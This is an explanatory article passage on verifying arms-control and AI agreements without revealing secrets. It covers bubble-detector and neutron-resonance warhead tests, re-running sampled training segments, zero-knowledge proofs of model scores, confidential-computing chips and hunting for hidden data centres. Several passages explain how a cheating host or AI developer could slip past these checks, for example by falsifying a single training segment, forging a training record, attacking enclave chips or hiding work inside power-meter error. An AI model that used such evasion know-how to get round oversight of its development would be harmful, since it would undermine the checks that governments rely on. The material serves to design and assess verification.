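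If the totals match, the bags almost certainly matched too. Bob can't work out how many marbles were in a bag because he never saw how many were in the bucket. If Alice had rigged one pair, there was only a one-in-ten chance that Bob would leave it unchecked.

Two years later, the three researchers published a version for warheads in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). It uses bubble detectors, which are tubes of gel full of tiny liquid droplets. A fast neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay in the gel and accumulate, so the host can create some before the inspection, and the detector needs no electronics that either side could tamper with.

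During the inspection, a beam of neutrons passes through the object and onto an array of these detectors. Some parts of a warhead block more neutrons than others, so detectors that started at zero would record an image of the design. The host prevents this by preloading each detector with the complement of the count the host expects it to record.

Suppose a detector would collect 1,000 bubbles with nothing in the way, but only 300 behind a genuine warhead. The host preloads it with 700. A detector behind a denser part of the warhead might collect only 100, so the host preloads that one with 900. If the object is genuine, every detector ends up with about 1,000 bubbles, and the image is flat. The counts vary at random by about 32, the square root of 1,000. If a fake produces 450 bubbles in the first detector instead of 300, the total is 1,150, which exceeds the target by nearly five times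 the normal variation.

The random variation must not reveal anything either. If the host could preload exactly 700 bubbles every time, only the other 300 would vary, and the readings would have a standard deviation of about 17 instead of 32. An inspector who saw enough readings could then infer the 300. The host therefore uses neutrons for the preload as well, so it varies in the same random way. The final counts then look just like counts from a beam with no object in it, which the inspector could have produced without visiting.

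This secrecy comes from physics and statistics, so the cryptographic weaknesses that AI companies reported in December 2026 don't affect it.

### Why the inspector chooses the detectors

A dishonest host could preload a detector to suit the fake. If the fake lets 450 through, a preload of 550 brings the total to 1,000. To prevent this, the host has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at the last moment which set to use for the reference warhead and which for the object under test.

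| | Honest preload of 700 | Rigged preload of 550 |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine warhead (300) | 1,000 | 850 |
| Fake (450) | 1,150 | 1,000 |

If the host rigs one set, the inspector has a one-in-two chance of pairing it with the genuine warhead, in which case both readings will be wrong. If the host rigs both sets, the genuine warhead is certain to give 850. The host therefore has at best an even chance of escaping detection in each round, and a one-in-32 chance of escaping it in all five rounds if the detectors are freshly prepared each time. A compromise preload of 625 would give 925 and 1,075. Either reading might pass as random error in one detector, but not if the same error appeared in many detectors over several rounds.

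*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) presents simulations of what the method could detect. In one, removing 543 grams of tungsten from a ring inside the test object, about 7 per cent of its tungsten, detectably changed the neutron counts.

### From metal cubes to uranium

In 2016 researchers at Princeton tried the method in a laboratory, using two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel in place of a warhead. They arranged the cubes in a pattern under an aluminium cover and placed seven bubble detectors in a row behind them. They added up the bubble counts from ten exposures, aiming for a total of about 1,190 in each detector.

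When the pattern matched the reference, the counts varied around the target about as much as chance would predict. The researchers then tested four fakes. In the first three, they swapped the pattern from left to right, added a steel cube, or removed one, and the counts were too far off for chance to plausibly explain. In the fourth, they replaced a steel cube with an aluminium one. This made a much smaller difference, and a genuine object would produce one as large about 1.3 per cent of the time. An inspector who rejected every object with a difference that large would reject about 13 in every 1,000 real warheads, so catching subtle fakes requires longer or repeated measurements.

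The experiment used one viewing angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, Engel and Danagoulian (2019) pointed out that fast neutrons interact in similar ways with different isotopes (variants of the same element). A host might therefore be able to keep a weapons-grade plutonium core, which is more than 90 per cent plutonium-239, and hand over a reactor-grade one, which is about 60 per cent.

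Engel and Danagoulian used slower neutrons instead, because each isotope absorbs these at its own energies. The host places a filter of secret composition in the beam, so the inspector sees the combined absorption of the filter and the object. The inspector measures the reference and the test object through the same filter and checks that the results agree. The researchers used molybdenum and tungsten in place of two plutonium isotopes, and measurements of about five minutes revealed objects with the wrong mixture. A box that looked identical to the reference cylinder from the front failed the test once the researchers turned it.

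Engel and Danagoulian estimate that a 6.5-centimetre layer of a warhead's conventional explosive would weaken a beam of slow neutrons about a thousandfold. The host would therefore have to dismantle the weapon first, under joint supervision, and present only the plutonium core.

Researchers have since made the equipment portable and tested it on nuclear material. *Isotopic Measurements of SNM using a Portable Neutron Resonance Transmission System* (2026) reports measurements of highly enriched uranium, depleted uranium and reactor-grade plutonium. Within two hours of data collection, each material's characteristic absorption was visible, and the estimated compositions were within 5 or 6 per cent of the known values.

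Such a system normally records a detailed spectrum on a computer, which brings back the problem of trusting the computer. Kowitt and colleagues replaced the computer with a circuit of about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and transistors, large enough to X-ray or take apart. Slower neutrons arrive later, so the circuit can select neutrons of a particular energy by counting only those that arrive within an agreed window of a few millionths of a second. A row of lights displays the total. Only 15 of the components carry the raw signal.

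Kowitt and colleagues compared a foil of highly enriched uranium with a plate of depleted uranium. They divided the count at an energy that uranium-235 absorbs by the count at an energy that it doesn't. The ratio was 0.37 for the enriched foil and 0.48 for the depleted plate, a gap of six standard errors. They also describe a safeguard against rigged equipment. If the inspectors supply ten copies of the device, the host can take eight apart and leave two for the inspection. If two copies were rigged, the chance that both were left for the inspection would be 1 in 45.

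No one has yet tested the circuit on plutonium or on a fake with the wrong shape, and none of these experiments used a real warhead. The physics of the comparison now looks sound, but the engineering has only reached tests on foils and plates.

### The reference warhead and the missing ones

A perfect match proves only that two objects are the same. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States noted in their review *Zero Knowledge Protocol* (2015) that all the objects could match because they are identical empty containers. Inspectors therefore need a reference warhead that they already trust, and the 2014 design requires it at every inspection.

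Engel and Danagoulian propose that inspectors get a reference warhead by visiting a missile base unannounced and picking a missile at random. A state that relies on its missiles to deter an attack is unlikely to fill them with dummies. Inspectors and hosts would then keep the weapon under seal and guard it together all the way to the test site. This is a good solution for warheads on missiles, but it doesn't help with a type that the host keeps only in storage, where using a dummy wouldn't reduce its readiness. Princeton University (2016) listed the reference warhead as an open question after its experiment, along with whether anyone could safely aim neutron beams at real warheads where states keep them.

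Marleau and colleagues also worried that a failed test could leak secrets. If the neutron source didn't switch on, the detector in the earlier example would still show its preload of 700, and the inspector would learn that a genuine warhead lets 300 through. If the object were slightly out of position, its edges would appear in the image. Even errors too small to notice in one test might combine over many tests to form a picture.

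Glaser and Goldston suggested a remedy that works like a cryptographic commitment. Somebody photographs the detectors without looking at them and leaves the film undeveloped. The host checks the detectors in private and releases them only if they reveal no secrets. The inspector then develops the film to confirm that the host did not alter the detectors. This remedy has a drawback that Marleau and colleagues noted in a similar idea. A host who may withhold a bad result regains some of the control that the inspector's random choice took away. A treaty could count every withheld result as a failure, but then a faulty neutron source could cause a diplomatic crisis.

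None of these methods can find a warhead that the host never declares. Glaser and Goldston called this problem very important but left it aside. Perry addresses part of it with a "Warhead Passport", a chain of cryptographic commitments that records each warhead's movements, maintenance and eventual dismantling. Zero-knowledge proofs show that every new entry obeys the treaty, for example that nobody has moved a warhead to a forbidden site. The other state can later challenge selected entries, which the owner must then reveal.

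The passport combines an American hash function with a Russian one, so that the commitments stay secure as long as either function does. Perry's team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. The system takes its entries from each state's own inventory database and cannot prove mathematically that the database is complete. Perry argues that keeping a false database would be risky, because a state might lose track of its own weapons and foreign intelligence might spot the inconsistencies. That is plausible for a large fraud, but a state that left out a few dozen warheads from the start would have much less to keep consistent.

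### Re-running part of an AI's training

If governments agreed to limit the training of dangerous AI models, or to test models before releasing them, they would face a similar problem. An AI company's main secret is the model, a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking what a company or state has declared and looking for what it hasn't. A declaration could be false, or it could be true and reveal a breach, such as training on forbidden biological data.

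Unlike a warhead, a training run can be partly repeated by an inspector. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to verify compliance with rules on large-scale training, and much of the later work builds on it. The developer keeps a record of the run, including the training data and copies of the model saved at regular intervals. The inspector picks random segments of the run, repeats the training from the saved copy at the start of each using the declared data, and checks that the result roughly matches the next saved copy.

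Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the developer has falsified 50 of them. Repeating 60 segments chosen at random would use 6 per cent of the original computing and have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one falsified segment. If the developer had falsified only one segment, perhaps to slip in some forbidden data, the same check would have a 6 per cent chance of catching it. Sampling therefore suits rules about the overall size and purpose of a run better than a ban on any use of a particular file.

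Baker and colleagues describe running these checks on a small "trusted cluster" that both sides guard, to keep the inspector from stealing the model. The inspector supplies and secures the chips, so the developer can't rig the result. The developer controls the building and everything that leaves it, and can limit the output to little more than "pass" or "fail".

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that this method was one to six years away. It also warned that a determined cheat might invent a false training record that leads to the same weights. Researchers have proposed extra tests to catch such forgeries, but the inspector has no equivalent of the warhead test's flat count of 1,000, which a fake warhead can produce only if the preload matches it.

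### The cost of proving it mathematically

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer could show that it had followed the declared procedure without giving anyone else access to the model. The obstacle is the computing needed to produce the proof. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) judge in *zkLLMPoT* that proving every step of a large language model's training is still impractical. They cite Kaizen, a 2024 system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a small image-recognition network. At that speed, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years, and the largest models are vastly bigger than that network.

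Researchers have reduced the computation that proofs require by proving narrower claims. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers only a kind of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) that adjusts a small set of added numbers. Liang and colleagues leave out training and prove how well the finished model scores on a test. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights. The auditor chooses the test passages only after that, so the developer can't tailor the model to them. The developer then runs the model on the passages and proves that the committed weights produced the score.

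| What the developer proves | Largest reported case | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Every step of ordinary training (Kaizen) | A small image-recognition network | About 15 minutes per step |
| Limited fine-tuning (*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*) | A language model with a small set of adjustable numbers | 17 to 31 seconds per step |
| A score on the auditor's test (Liang and colleagues) | A language model with 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the main operations on one passage |

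Checking a proof is much faster than producing it. An auditor can verify the test score in less than half a second, and the fine-tuning proof in about a fifth of a second on a laptop.

The 131 seconds is the total time for selected parts of the calculation on a passage of 512 tokens (a few hundred words). If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a model with a trillion weights would need nearly three hours per passage on the same equipment. That is slow, but a company could accept the delay for a short test before releasing a model. Proving a complete frontier training run in this way is still far from feasible.

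A proven test score also doesn't show what data the model learned from, or that the company has no other, more dangerous model. The company could even pass the test with one model and offer the public another. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* suggests a public registry of audited models, with cryptographic evidence that each answer a user receives comes from the registered model.

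### Chips that vouch for themselves

Secure enclaves avoid most of this overhead because, instead of producing a proof, the chip signs a statement of what it ran. On AI chips this is usually called confidential computing, and companies including Nvidia and Huawei have built or announced versions of it. A chip could certify that particular code and data produced a particular model, or that a model passed a test, without revealing the model or the test questions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes hardware that would confirm that a run met the agreed limits without revealing how much computing it used or its exact test results.

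This approach has come closest to practical use. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, Andrew Trask's organization. But the participants in that pilot wanted it to work, whereas under a treaty the chips might sit for years in a building that belongs to a state determined to cheat, whose engineers would have plenty of time to open and attack them.

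Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips would withstand this. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this security technology. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw once the chip is made, and replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. China and the United States would also have little reason to believe certificates signed by chips made in the other country.

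Baker and colleagues therefore also consider separate devices that both sides could inspect, much like the circuit for warheads. Some would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips. Others would measure electricity use, to check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing. These could be simpler and easier to trust, but less precise. If power meters left 5 per cent of the activity in a data centre of 100,000 chips unexplained, that would equal the work of 5,000 chips. Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI development as the use of thousands of chips over several months, so a violation could fall within the margin of error.

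A stricter option is a chip that runs only with regularly renewed permission. That would make even a hidden data centre useless for forbidden work, but it would also let whoever grants permission shut down another country's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Whatever the treaty promised, a state that feared sanctions or war would still have good reason to refuse such chips.

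### Finding hidden data centres

As with warheads, even the best proof about a declared site cannot show whether undeclared ones exist. AI chips are easier to track than warheads in one respect, because companies make and sell them openly. Inspectors could follow random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction and investigate any that went missing. The millions of chips already in use would be harder to trace. Satellites can spot a large new data centre, but perhaps not one underground or underwater, and developers are getting better at spreading training across many small sites.

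People may be the best means available today of detecting a secret training project. Such a project needs engineers, suppliers and builders, and any of them might talk. Google's paper on its Gemini models lists 1,254 contributors, and OpenAI's on GPT-4 lists 287. Baker and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, with regular meetings in person so that an employer can't easily silence them. These channels need no new technology, and they could also expose attempts to tamper with the chips or sensors. But a state can choose its most loyal staff and watch them closely, and it will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the research.

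Baker and colleagues don't expect any of these measures to work forever, because chips and training methods keep improving and the same model takes less computing each year. They see verification as a way to keep watch on the most advanced models while societies prepare defences. Most of their methods would not detect small users, which protects the privacy of everyone with an ordinary computer but would also let a few people run a stolen model on a handful of chips unnoticed.
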